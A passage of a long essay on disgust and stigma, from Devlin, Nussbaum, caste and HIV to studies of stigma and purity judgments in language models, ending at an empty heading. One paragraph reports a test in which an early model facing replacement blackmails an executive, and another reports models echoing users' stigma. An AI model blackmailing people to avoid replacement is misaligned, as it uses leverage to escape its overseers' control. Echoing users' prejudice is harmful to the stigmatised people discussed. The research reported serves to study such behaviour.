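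Devlin argued that shared ideas of right and wrong hold a society together, and that a society may use the law to protect them. He thought lawmakers should identify these ideas by asking what an ordinary juror would think, even if the juror's opinion is mostly a feeling. According to The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, he also thought they should tolerate as much liberty as possible, respect privacy, and be slow to act on feelings that might subside. But he held that tolerance reaches its limit when ordinary people react to something with enough "intolerance, indignation and disgust".

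Devlin claims less for disgust than Kass does. He uses it only as evidence of how strongly people hold a moral rule, and it can be good evidence of that even when the rule is mistaken. So critics can't refute him just by showing that people are often disgusted by things that aren't wrong.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked a different step in Devlin's argument, the claim that breaking a shared rule endangers society. He said Devlin had no evidence that what two men do in private weakens society. If Devlin meant that a society *is* its current morality, then every change in sexual morals would destroy one society and create another, which is absurd. Hart added that a widespread feeling may come from prejudice, superstition or misunderstanding, and that lawmakers should check before they imprison people because of it. He also argued that if the law protected people from the distress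 of merely knowing what their neighbours do in private, everyone would be free to do only what nobody else seriously minds.

Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, and society did not fall apart. Devlin's supporters could say that the shared morality had already changed by then. Philosophers have not all sided with Hart either. *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited* notes that in 2013, when a journal marked fifty years since Hart's book on the subject, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better of the argument. But someone can agree with Devlin that the law may enforce some shared morals, such as respect for corpses, and still refuse to use disgust to choose which ones.

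American courts went through a similar dispute. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy and accepted most citizens' moral disapproval as a sufficient basis for it. Ten years later, in *Romer v. Evans*, it struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that stopped the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. The justices could explain so broad a measure only by animus, or hostility toward the people it affected. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court overruled *Bowers* and fairly directly rejected Devlin's position, holding that a majority's traditional view of a practice as immoral is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime.

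In *Sexual Orientation and Constitutional Law*, a lecture about her book, Nussbaum describes these cases as a retreat from the politics of disgust. She had been an expert witness at the Colorado trial. In her view, the justices in *Bowers* could not imagine that gay people wanted what other people want from sex and love, and the justices in *Lawrence* could. But neither animus nor moral disapproval has to involve disgust, since a voter may think gay sex sinful without feeling revulsion. Nussbaum answers this voter without mentioning disgust. Orthodox Jews have religious reasons not to eat pork, she says, and nobody thinks those are reasons to ban it for everyone. If that answer is good, her case against the laws holds even if she is wrong about the psychology behind them.

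Nussbaum may well be partly wrong. Case, in *A Lot to Ask*, reads her as putting disgust at the root of all opposition to gay rights. Where people no longer voice disgust, Nussbaum says they now hide it. Both open disgust and its absence would then fit her claim, which makes it very hard to test. She also says that the disgust is felt mainly by men who imagine being penetrated, and that lesbians have provoked it much less often. But bans on same-sex marriage applied to women too, so something other than this disgust must have helped to support the bans.

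### Are easily disgusted people more prejudiced?

Nussbaum's evidence is mostly history and political rhetoric, but psychologists have also looked for a link between disgust and stigma in individuals. In 2009 Yoel Inbar and colleagues relied on the finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. Students read about a music video director whose decision had the side effect of encouraging couples to kiss in public. When the couples were gay men, students with higher disgust sensitivity were more likely to say that the director had encouraged them intentionally, although most students did not say there was anything wrong with doing so. Disgust sensitivity made no such difference when the couples were straight. In a second study, the more easily disgusted students were also slower to pair pleasant words with gay people than with straight people.

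Other researchers have since used ordinary questionnaires, and a meta-analysis by Kiss, Morrison and Morrison (2020) found that people who are easily disgusted tend to have more negative attitudes to gay men. Clark and Fessler mention similar findings for hostility to foreigners.

These correlations don't show what causes what. Easily disgusted people are also more conservative on average, and a conservative upbringing might produce both the disgust and the disapproval. The comparison with straight couples rules out the explanation that easily disgusted people just judge everybody more harshly, but they might still dislike unconventional sex for some other reason. People who already disapprove of gay men might also learn to be disgusted by them.

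In a 2012 experiment, Inbar and two colleagues asked people to rate their warmth towards various social groups, some of them in a room with a foul smell. Those in the smelly room rated gay men less warmly than the others did. The smell had only a weak effect on ratings of lesbians and no consistent effect on ratings of African Americans or the elderly.

Nussbaum would expect the difference between gay men and lesbians, but not the result for African Americans, because she thinks racists also project filth onto black people. The experiment was small and included many groups, so one of them could easily have shown an effect by chance. The similar experiments on smells and moral judgment mostly failed to replicate in large samples, and this one needs to be repeated with a large sample too before anyone relies on it. Even a clear failure to replicate wouldn't refute Nussbaum, because she is talking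 about disgust at gay men themselves.

### How touch and food create rank

The Indian caste system organises a whole society around ideas of contamination. Its traditional rules govern who may touch whom, who may draw water from which well, and whose cooking a person may eat. In many villages, people accept boiled rice from fewer castes than they do food fried in clarified butter, because the rice is thought to carry pollution more easily.

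Contagion lends itself to ranking people because it works in only one direction, as when a fly spoils the soup but the soup doesn't clean the fly. Suppose priests take boiled rice only from other priests, farmers take it from priests and farmers, and leatherworkers take it from all three groups. A visitor who knew nothing about the religion could work out the ranking by watching who eats from whose kitchen. Every meal also reminds the leatherworkers of their low rank, even if nobody insults them.

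If a caste system allows only one group to remove dead animals and empty latrines, that group's members will spend more time near disgusting things, and everyone else can cite that as the reason for avoiding them. But the avoidance continues after the contact ends. A doctor from a formerly untouchable caste probably washes her hands more often than any of her neighbours, yet some of them may still keep a separate cup for her because they believe she inherited the pollution. First Things also reprints Nussbaum's remark that many societies apply similar rules to women during menstruation.

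India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, roughly 27 per cent of about 42,000 households still admitted to practising it in some form.

That figure measures behaviour, so it doesn't show how many of those households feel disgust. Some may keep the separate cup because their relatives would shun them if they didn't. Disgust may not have come first historically either. Landowners and priests gain a lot from having people who can't refuse the worst work, and the talk of pollution may have developed to justify an arrangement that force had already created. Even then, disgust would still matter, because it helps sustain the arrangement when nobody is using force.

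### HIV and the washed sweater

HIV spreads through sex, blood and shared needles, and from mother to baby, but not through clothes, cups or handshakes. In the 1980s and 1990s many people still avoided all contact with anyone who had it, and Rozin and his colleagues tried to find out why by asking about second-hand objects.

People are often reluctant to wear a stranger's clothes, even when the stranger is healthy and the clothes have been washed. Rozin, Markwith and McCauley (1994) compared this reluctance with how people felt about a sweater and other things used by different men, including one who had lost a leg in an accident, one with tuberculosis and one who had committed murder. Any extra reluctance could not come from fear of infection in the case of the man who had lost a leg, but it could in the case of the man with tuberculosis. In the murderer's case, it had to be moral. The researchers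 concluded that aversion to people with AIDS combines discomfort about strangers, fear of infection, a sense of moral taint, and a feeling that misfortune is contagious.

Medical facts reduce only the fear of infection, and even that slowly. A health campaign can therefore teach people how the virus spreads and still leave much of the aversion in place. The moral part of the aversion also connects this stigma with the one against gay men. Many people distinguished between "innocent" patients, who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion, and those who had caught it through sex, although a sweater worn by either is equally safe.

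Some avoidance of sick people is sensible, as defenders of disgust can fairly point out. It is prudent to keep away from someone who is coughing with untreated tuberculosis, or to use a condom with a partner whose HIV status is unknown. Prudent avoidance is limited to the ways a disease actually spreads, and it ends when the risk does. For example, people whose treatment keeps HIV at undetectable levels do not transmit it through sex. A host who accepts this but still won't let such a guest use the good glasses is no longer avoiding a disease. Stigma can even make infection more likely, because fear of being stigmatized gives people a reason not to get tested.

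### From disgusting to immoral

Calling a group dirty does more damage because people also think that dirty people are bad. Laurent and Li found that readers thought worse of a shoplifter if he ate his own dead skin. They tested this further with 238 students, who read about two men. One man urinated on a school fence near children, and the other bought dinner for a penniless stranger. For some students, the offender had disgusting habits, such as enjoying the smell of faeces, and the generous man was merely odd. For the rest, it was the other way round.

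Students rated the disgusting offender more immoral than the odd one, 4.50 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale. They also gave the disgusting man less credit for kindness, rating his moral character 5.81 after he bought the dinner, compared with 6.22 for the odd man. As in the earlier experiment, they did not judge the acts themselves significantly differently, and any difference in how much punishment or praise they recommended could have been chance. In another experiment, adults thought an eight-year-old with typical but messy habits was "naughtier" than an unusual child who loved vegetables.

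Each student was randomly assigned a description, so the habits must have caused the difference in ratings. It is less clear that the *feeling* of disgust caused it. Students reported being about equally disgusted whichever man had committed the offence, although they answered that question only after reading both stories. They may instead have inferred that a man with one unpleasant trait has others.

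The men in these stories actually have the disgusting habits, so the experiments cover only the second half of Nussbaum's account, in which people who seem disgusting come to seem bad. The first half, in which a society comes to see a clean and harmless group as filthy, rests on her historical examples. Still, a half-point difference in perceived character could matter a good deal to a defendant or a job applicant. Laurent and Li suggest that a prosecutor might benefit from making a defendant seem disgusting.

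### Anger, fear and disgust at bigots

Critics of Nussbaum say she blames disgust for effects that many emotions produce. Lynch mobs are angry, and governments that intern foreigners in wartime are usually afraid of them. Clark and Fessler review the small amount of experimental evidence that disgust leads people to see others as less than human. In one experiment, researchers divided people into two arbitrary groups according to whether they over- or underestimated in a guessing task. People already tended to some extent to associate their own group with humanity and the other with animals, and disgust strengthened this tendency. The comparison group was sad, so the experiment can't show whether anger would have had the same effect. Later research by Giner-Sorolla and Russell found that anger, fear and disgust each contribute. Anger and fear worked mostly through the belief that the other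 group meant harm, while disgust went with seeing the group as unnatural or contaminating.

Critics of disgust also cite brain scans, but this evidence has similar problems. When people looked at pictures of the homeless and of drug addicts, a region involved in thinking about other minds was less active than usual, and the insula, which is associated with disgust, was more active. But another team found insula activity when people thought about those who were homeless through no fault of their own, and the team interpreted it as pity.

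In *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2010), Nussbaum agrees that people should check every emotion against moral principles, including compassion, which can lead them to favour their families unfairly. She still singles out disgust because she sees it as a rejection of people's own animal nature. A more practical difference is that anger and fear can rest on claims that evidence could disprove, such as that immigrants take jobs or are violent, though many people will ignore the evidence. If someone still considers immigrants unclean after they wash, nothing the immigrants do can change that person's mind.

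Disgust can also be directed at persecutors, since people say that cruelty, corruption and racism disgust them too. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, quoted by Clark and Fessler, argues that liberals should redirect disgust rather than try to abolish it. He sees hate crime laws as an attempt to make bigots objects of disgust.

Clark and Fessler's most vivid example suggests that this is risky. In 2003 the American senator Rick Santorum mentioned homosexuality alongside sex with children and dogs. The columnist Dan Savage, who is gay, responded with a contest to redefine the word "santorum". The winning definition described a messy by-product of anal sex, and Savage's readers pushed it to the top of internet search results. The ridicule worked only because people find anal sex disgusting, so a campaign for gay rights was using the same disgust that Nussbaum blames for the laws against gay men.

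Disgust at racism, even where it is more than another word for anger, is a response to something racists do and can stop doing, whereas a person from an untouchable caste has nothing to stop. Nussbaum's objection is therefore strongest where people direct disgust at what someone *is*, and where the supposed contamination remains after washing, treatment or a change of job. Her objection doesn't require disgust to be the only or original cause of stigma. It is uncertain how much stigma would remain if the disgust disappeared. Nussbaum expects other kinds of hierarchy to weaken once people lose their aversion to touching one another, but none of the studies has tested that.

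### Do language models carry stigma?

Models learn from text in which people express all these attitudes. Most of the recent research concerns mental illness, which is not contagious. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) uses a method borrowed from a long-running American survey. The researchers gave five models vignettes about a person with the symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only everyday worries. They asked whether the model would be willing to work closely with this person, live next door, or have them marry into the family, and whether the person was likely to be violent. The 72 vignettes varied the person's sex, race and education. The models also had instructions based on clinical guidelines, which tell therapists not to stigmatise.

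GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama model 75 per cent. None of the models gave stigmatising answers about the person with everyday worries. Most gave more of them about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression, and every model always answered against having the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. Larger models did not consistently give fewer stigmatising answers.

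Some of these answers have an innocent explanation. The man who drinks is often hungover and cancels plans he made the day before, so reluctance to work closely with him could be a judgment about reliability. Asking a chatbot about its family is also odd. Moore and colleagues caution that a model's answers to survey questions may not match how it behaves elsewhere.

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added four conditions. They also read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The models' final answers were less stigmatising when they reasoned first, but the reasoning contained more stigma than the answers did. One model was willing to accept a depressed woman into the family because her condition was treatable, which suggests that it might have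 turned away someone with an untreatable condition. The more capable Claude models gave better final answers, but their reasoning did not show the same improvement.

The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, define stigma broadly. They wrote one vignette to depict an eating disorder, yet marked a model down for saying that the man in it "shows signs of an eating disorder". They argue that the model should have considered the wellness culture around him, but a therapist who missed the disorder would hardly do better. They also used Claude Opus 4.5 to find stigma in all the models' reasoning, including its own. Its judgments closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 100 examples, but that does not rule out some bias in its own favour.

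The amount of stigma found in models' replies depends a great deal on the test's format. In *SDARE-Bench*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight openly available models reply freely to invented users seeking advice, covering 93 stigmatised characteristics. A classifier trained on experts' ratings found stigma in 31 per cent of replies to single users. The figure was 2.4 per cent on an older test that allows only "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is only rough. More interestingly, the results also depended heavily on who was asking.

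| The user in the conversation | Replies that expressed stigma |
|---|---|
| Expresses stigma towards someone else | 69.0% |
| Backs up somebody else's stigma | 63.5% |
| Has the characteristic and is ashamed of it | 25.0% |
| Has the characteristic and faces stigma from others | 12.8% |

The models mostly went along with the user. When one person in a conversation expressed stigma and three others joined in, 97.5 per cent of the models' replies also expressed stigma. This seems to reflect a habit of agreeing more than a fixed attitude to stigmatised groups, and it could harm people in those groups whose relatives ask a chatbot what to do about them. None of the eight models was among the most capable of 2026, so the rates may be lower for the chatbots that most people use.

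The language of a conversation can also change how much stigma a model expresses. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model standard questionnaires about mental illness, in both English and Chinese. Both models generally scored higher on stigma in Chinese. On a scale about the shame of seeking help, for example, GPT-4o averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese. Xu and Hu connect this with research finding more stigma towards mental illness in East Asian societies. If they are right, the models have learned different attitudes from different bodies of text, and a developer who checks only the English answers will miss some of them. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatising language in patients' medical notes also skews models' clinical decisions.

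### Is any of this disgust?

These studies show that models express stigma, but not that disgust produced it, even in the people who wrote the training text. The available evidence points mostly to other causes. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes 470 texts about mental illness, 87 of which contained stigma. The label for contamination applied to only one of them, while 14 presented mental illness as a flaw of character and 14 as incompetence. Sankar and colleagues also had a label for contamination, meaning a fear of catching the condition, but danger stood out in the models' reasoning about schizophrenia and alcohol, and fear explains that at least as well as disgust does.

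Models are not much help in telling the two apart. Fong and colleagues asked eight models to identify the feeling behind a stigmatising remark, such as fear, disgust, anger or pity. The models were right 48 per cent of the time for single users and 34 per cent in group conversations, and did worse on this than on any other question about the remark. People might struggle too, because the researchers assigned the feeling before another model wrote the text, and the text may not always have conveyed it. But to explain a user's reaction, a model has to identify it correctly.

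Mental illness may also be a poor test of whether models have absorbed projective disgust. The disgust should show up more clearly in their answers about HIV, caste or people who clean sewers, where contamination is central to the stigma. A researcher could ask a model whether to share a kitchen with a person who has HIV, then ask the same question about a person with an equally serious illness that nobody thinks of as dirty, and compare the answers.

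Moore and colleagues' vignettes could be used for another test. The man with schizophrenia hears voices, believes that people are spying on him and has "stopped bathing regularly". Researchers could delete the remark about bathing, or add it to the description of the man with everyday worries, and see whether the models' stated willingness to have either man as a neighbour changes.

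## How language models rate purity violations

Researchers have given language models the same sanctity vignettes that psychologists give to people, and found that the models have picked up much of the common reaction to purity violations. On average, the models in these studies condemned purity violations somewhat less than Americans do, but the results varied widely by type of violation.

### Rating an act from 0 to 4

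In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Most of the vignettes describe a violation of one of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty). The rest describe behavior that merely breaks a social norm, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those from a sample of Americans, which Scott Clifford and colleagues had published with the vignettes in 2015.

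The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one sanctity vignette, a man has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it for dinner. The Americans gave this an average of 3.0, or "very wrong". A single answer from a model would hide how close it came to giving a different one. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis could see how probable each answer was, so the score combines the three likeliest ratings (*s*), each multiplied by its probability (*p*):

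score = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "3" a probability of 60 per cent, "2" a probability of 30 per cent and "4" a probability of 8 per cent. Its score for the chicken is 3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.08 = 2.72, which is 0.28 below the American average. The formula treats the missing 2 per cent as zeros, so the model looks very slightly more lenient than it is. For the other models, Kirgis asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Finally, Kirgis averaged the differences between each model and people over all the vignettes for a foundation.

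The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests this may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. In earlier surveys, American liberals gave the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more equally. The models' ratings therefore lean towards those of American liberals.

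Kirgis also reports that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. This result is less clear for sanctity. Kirgis bases the finding on a plot that compresses each model's scores into two dimensions, and describes the drift as a move away from "foundations like loyalty and authority" and towards care, fairness and liberty. Sanctity mattered mainly on the second dimension, which separated models that gave it more weight from models that gave more weight to fairness and liberty. Each company had only two to six models, so the effect of size is also hard to separate from other changes in training. Newer models have since superseded all 21, so the ratings are best read as a record of the models companies were releasing up to early 2025.

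### Which of two acts is worse?

A rating on a scale doesn't show what a model does when two moral concerns conflict. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast choose the worse of two violations. They ran the tests between January and April 2026, and left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't let outsiders see the probabilities of Claude's answers.

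The vignettes came from the 2015 set. The researchers divided care into physical and emotional harm, which made seven kinds of violation, and arranged the vignettes in six blocks of seven, from the most severe to the least. Each block yields 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and had to answer "1" or "2". That gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets across all models.

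If a model chooses by how wrong it takes each act to be, its choices should be transitive. When it treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should also treat A as worse than C. In three acts from the second block, a husband forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved, a boy throws rocks at cows, and a man in a bar watches a video on his phone of people having sex with animals. A model's choices would be circular if it treated the husband as worse than the boy, the boy as worse than the man in the bar, and the man in the bar as worse than the husband. No set of wrongness scores could produce those choices. Grok's choices among these three acts were circular in one of the two presentations.

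Because models answer with probabilities, the researchers set two standards for whether a set of choices follows a ranking. The weak standard requires the model to favour the higher-ranked act in every pair with a probability of at least 50 per cent, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The decisive standard requires at least 90 per cent, and only eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2.

A third standard allowed a model to draw on several rankings, as if its answers came from a group of people with different priorities. Thirteen sets met it. A model can meet the weak standard but fail this one. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. This meets the weak standard, but no mixture of rankings could produce it, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

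The pass rate of 36 out of 60 shows that the models' choices have some structure, because a model that chose at random would almost never pass. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose one item from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24 per cent) form a consistent ranking.

This structure doesn't always reflect moral judgment, though. In the block that contains the frozen chicken, Llama ranked the chicken as the worst of the seven acts in one presentation and the least bad in the other. In 20 of the block's 21 pairs, it picked the same position both times, whatever act was in it. Gemini also did this in 20 of the 21 pairs. All four of these sets, two from each model, are among the 36 that passed the weak standard, so passing it doesn't prove that a model was weighing the acts at all.

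Swapping the order of the cases changed the ranking or the circles in 26 of 30 blocks across the five models. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders in three of its six blocks. Order also affects people's moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether it affects models more.

### Corpses, a chicken and offers of sex

Of the seven kinds of violation, the models ranked sanctity least consistently, placing it first in some sets and last in others. Much of this variation was due to the order of the two acts for Llama and Gemini, while GPT-5.2's ranking depended far more on which purity violation was used. The table compares GPT-5.2's rankings with the ratings of the American respondents, which Wasson and colleagues list for every vignette.

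| Sanctity vignette | American rating | Place among the seven acts, by American ratings | Place given by GPT-5.2 (two presentations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drunk elderly man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar | 3.4 | joint third | fifth, sixth |
| A man in a bar watches people having sex with animals on his phone | 3.3 | joint second | no consistent ranking |
| A woman has sex with a loved one who has just died | 3.3 | second | first, first |
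| A morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body | 3.2 | joint first | second, second |
| A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it | 3.0 | first | second, first |
| A gay man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink | 2.6 | second | sixth, seventh |

Like the Americans, GPT-5.2 ranked the acts with corpses and the chicken among the worst in their blocks, but it ranked the two men who offer sex in a bar near the bottom, which the Americans did not. DeepSeek also ranked the woman with the dead loved one second in both presentations and the drunk man fifth and last. An act's rank depends partly on what else is in its block, and the drunk man's block includes a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. The comparison with the Americans is also indirect, because they rated acts on a scale instead of choosing between them, so their rankings come from average ratings.

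The corpses have relatives, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to harm in those cases, as Gray and colleagues would expect. The chicken case is harder to explain that way. GPT-5.2 treated it as worse than a girl laughing when she realises her friend's father is the janitor, and in one presentation as worse than a man whipping his pony for getting loose, although the girl and the man both hurt someone. At least one widely used model has therefore learned to condemn an act with no obvious victim more strongly than some acts with one, much as the American respondents did.

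The two bar vignettes are different because whoever accepts the offer does so willingly. The low ranks could come from training that discourages models from condemning consensual sex or gay men, or from text by people who already don't condemn them. Either way, the gap between the model and the Americans doesn't look like a defect. The vignette mentions that the man is gay, and some respondents may have rated him more harshly for it. A developer who wanted a model to match the American average on this item might have to teach it some of the prejudice that Nussbaum describes.

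### Lower ratings but a high rank

When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all blocks and both orders, the disorder mostly disappeared. Four of the five models now had a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation, disloyalty as the least bad, and sanctity second or third. This is close to how the Americans rated the same vignettes, with averages of just over 3.1 for both physical harm and sanctity, and 2.1 for loyalty.

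Wasson and colleagues call the clean ranking an artefact of averaging because it matches none of the sets it came from. They are right about three of the four models, but their own tables show that GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to the one it gave, both times, in the block with the morgue employee. Even for GPT-5.2, the average is a poor guide to sanctity, because it puts sanctity second although the model ranks one purity violation first and another last.

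Wasson and colleagues' finding that models rank sanctity high is consistent with Kirgis's finding that they take it less seriously than people do. Kirgis compared a model's ratings with people's, while Wasson and colleagues compared a model's choices with its other choices. Suppose a model gives physical harm an average of 3.5, sanctity 2.9 and loyalty 1.4 (again, invented numbers). Its figure for sanctity is lower than the Americans' 3.1, but sanctity is still its second-worst violation, well ahead of loyalty.

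The rankings also suggest that the models in Kirgis's study may have had a lower average rating for sanctity because they were lenient about a few vignettes on sexual conduct. They could still have condemned the chicken and the corpses as strongly as people do. This is only a guess, since the two studies had only one model in common, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ratings for the individual vignettes would show whether it is right.

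### A direction for sanctity

A one-digit answer shows little about how a model arrived at it, so Yu and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. They calculated a direction for sanctity by taking the model's average activity on sanctity vignettes and subtracting its average on contrasting ones. They used about 200 one-sentence vignettes for each foundation and about 200 more about social norms. Some came from the 2015 set, and another model wrote the rest in the same style for experts to check. They recorded the model's activity at the last word of each vignette. In the smaller Llama model, this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers in each layer.

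They then measured how far the model's activity on Reddit posts pointed in this direction. If the direction captures sanctity, posts that people labelled as about sanctity should score higher than posts with no moral content.

The labelled posts scored higher than the non-moral ones in all seven models that had not been post-trained. The largest difference was 0.71 standard deviations, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups of posts still overlapped heavily. Averaged over the five foundations, a labelled post outscored a non-moral one in Qwen2.5-7B about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction captures a real difference between the groups, but it would be a poor way to classify any single post.

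Post-training had different effects in different model families. It strengthened the separation for sanctity by 0.25 standard deviations in Mistral-7B, weakened the separation for all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, and had little effect in the largest Llama model. These results show that what a model learns about sanctity from human text can survive post-training in a stronger or weaker form, but not that any company meant to make its model more or less concerned with purity.

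Yu and colleagues also found that sanctity lay unusually far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the smaller Llama model after post-training, for example, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, while loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Moral foundations theory groups sanctity with loyalty and authority, and Kirgis found that models that rate violations of one of the three severely tend to rate violations of the others severely too. The two results are compatible because Kirgis compared verdicts across models, whereas Yu and colleagues compared topics within a single model.

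Subject matter may explain a good part of the distance. Five of the six sanctity vignettes in the table above are about sex and the sixth is about a corpse, while authority vignettes are about bosses, parents and judges. Yu and colleagues found that their sanctity vignettes were similar in length and emotional tone to those about social norms. They did not match the vignettes by subject matter, so their direction for sanctity may partly reflect talk about bodies.

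The team also broke the direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many narrower features. In the smaller post-trained Llama model, they linked two features to sanctity with some confidence. One responded to text about health and immunity, and the other to praise of saints and pious women. Before post-training, the linked features were about Christian teaching for children and modern threats to health, such as chemicals that poison the body. Moral foundations theory groups disease and holiness under sanctity, so the result is suggestive. But GPT-5.1 wrote the feature descriptions, and although experts checked them, some of the matches look loose. For example, the excerpt for the health and immunity feature lists a drug's metabolism and half-life, which have little to do with purity.

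To test whether the sanctity direction affects what a model says, Yu and colleagues added it to the model's activity while the model answered a moral questionnaire, a method they call steering. They added at most 20 per cent of the activity's usual size. Adding the direction raised the model's score on the purity items and subtracting it lowered the score, with the score changing nearly linearly with the amount. For sanctity, steering worked in all 14 models. It barely affected general ability, as the 11 models they checked lost at most about two percentage points on a knowledge test. Post-training made the smaller Llama model and Mistral easier to steer and the Qwen models harder.

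The direction therefore influences a model's answers and isn't just a by-product of processing text about sanctity. The experiment used only a questionnaire, so a developer who turned sanctity down this way might get a model that scores lower on purity items but still tells a user that her friend's habits are degrading.

### Is there any disgust in it?

A model could have a direction for sanctity without one for disgust. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used 171 emotion words, including "disgusted". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that way, without using the word. To find each emotion's direction, the researchers averaged the model's activity over that emotion's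 stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

These directions affect behaviour. In one test scenario, the model discovers that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. With no direction added, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the direction for "desperate" made blackmail more common across such scenarios, and adding "calm" made it rarer. The researchers concluded that the model had largely inherited the directions from pretraining. They also stress that these findings do not show that the model feels anything.

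The paper illustrates a dozen emotions most fully, including anger, fear and guilt but not disgust. It cites work by Zhang and Zhong, who found that anger and disgust overlap inside language models. This overlap would fit the loose way English speakers use "disgusting", and would make it harder to tell which emotion is behind a model's condemnation. When a user asked Claude to help make a game more engaging for young, poorer players who were already spending heavily on its chance-based features, the direction for anger was active as the model reasoned about the harm.

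The same method could test whether disgust contributes to a model's verdicts on purity. A researcher could suppress the direction for "disgusted" while the model rates the frozen chicken and the whipped pony. If the rating for the chicken fell and the rating for the pony didn't, disgust would be contributing to the verdict on the chicken. This would be a more direct test than psychologists can run with fart spray, because the researcher would be changing the disgust at the act itself.

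The result would still need careful interpretation, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same directions for its own replies, the user and characters in a story. These directions mostly represent whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words. If the "disgusted" direction became active when the model read about the chicken, it might represent what an onlooker would feel. Suppressing it might then lower the rating by making the model worse at predicting people's reactions.

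### Do these questionnaires measure anything in a model?

The vignettes and their average human ratings have been public since 2015, so models have probably read some of them in training and could be repeating the ratings from memory. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only repeated the ratings would not differ from the Americans in a consistent direction, as Kirgis's models did, or change its answer about the chicken when the two acts swap places. New vignettes would be a better safeguard against memorization. Yu and colleagues had 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rate both old and newly written vignettes on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were close, at 3.45 for the old and 3.31 for the new. Researchers could therefore use the new ones to test whether models rate unfamiliar purity violations the same way.

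Changes in order and wording are a more serious problem. Wasson and colleagues cite several studies that question whether tests designed for people work on models. When people answer a questionnaire, certain answers tend to go together, but models' answers often don't show these patterns. In one study, models' apparent traits disappeared once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models' stated values did not predict their judgments of particular cases. That result matters for the steering experiment because Yu and colleagues measured the effect of steering with a questionnaire about general principles. Steering may make a model agree more strongly that purity matters without changing how it judges the morgue employee.

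Most people also don't ask a chatbot to answer with a single digit. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning because they needed the probability of the first word, and they acknowledge that models often reach different conclusions when they can elaborate. Reasoning nearly removed the effect of an unpleasant passage on one small model's choices, and it might also make purity judgments steadier. It might make them more lenient too, if a model's reasoning finds no victim and it therefore doesn't condemn the act. Researchers could test this simply by asking for the reasons before the rating.

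The comparison with people is limited because only about 30 Americans from an online panel rated each vignette, more than ten years ago, and the averages can hide disagreement among them. An average of 2.6 for the gay man in the bar could mean that nearly everybody found his behaviour moderately wrong, or that about 20 people found it extremely wrong and ten saw nothing wrong with it. In the second case, a model's rating of 2.6 would match no respondent's rating, and a rating of 0 would match a third of them despite being far from the average.

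Americans are also a small share of the people who use these models. A model that rated it wrong for a bereaved son to eat chicken, as Shweder's Brahmins did, would look badly calibrated against an American sample. Kirgis accepts that one sample makes a weak baseline and asks whether models should match a human average at all, or whether the target should change with the culture and politics of the person asking.

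## From Delphi to written constitutions: what developers have chosen to pass on

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi, a model named after the Greek oracle and designed solely to match human moral judgments. The companies behind today's chatbots instead write long documents describing the character or rules they want a model to have.

Instead of an incest scenario, McHugh's team used the story of a family that eats its dog after a car kills it, and that story is a useful test of both approaches.

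### Delphi learns from the crowd

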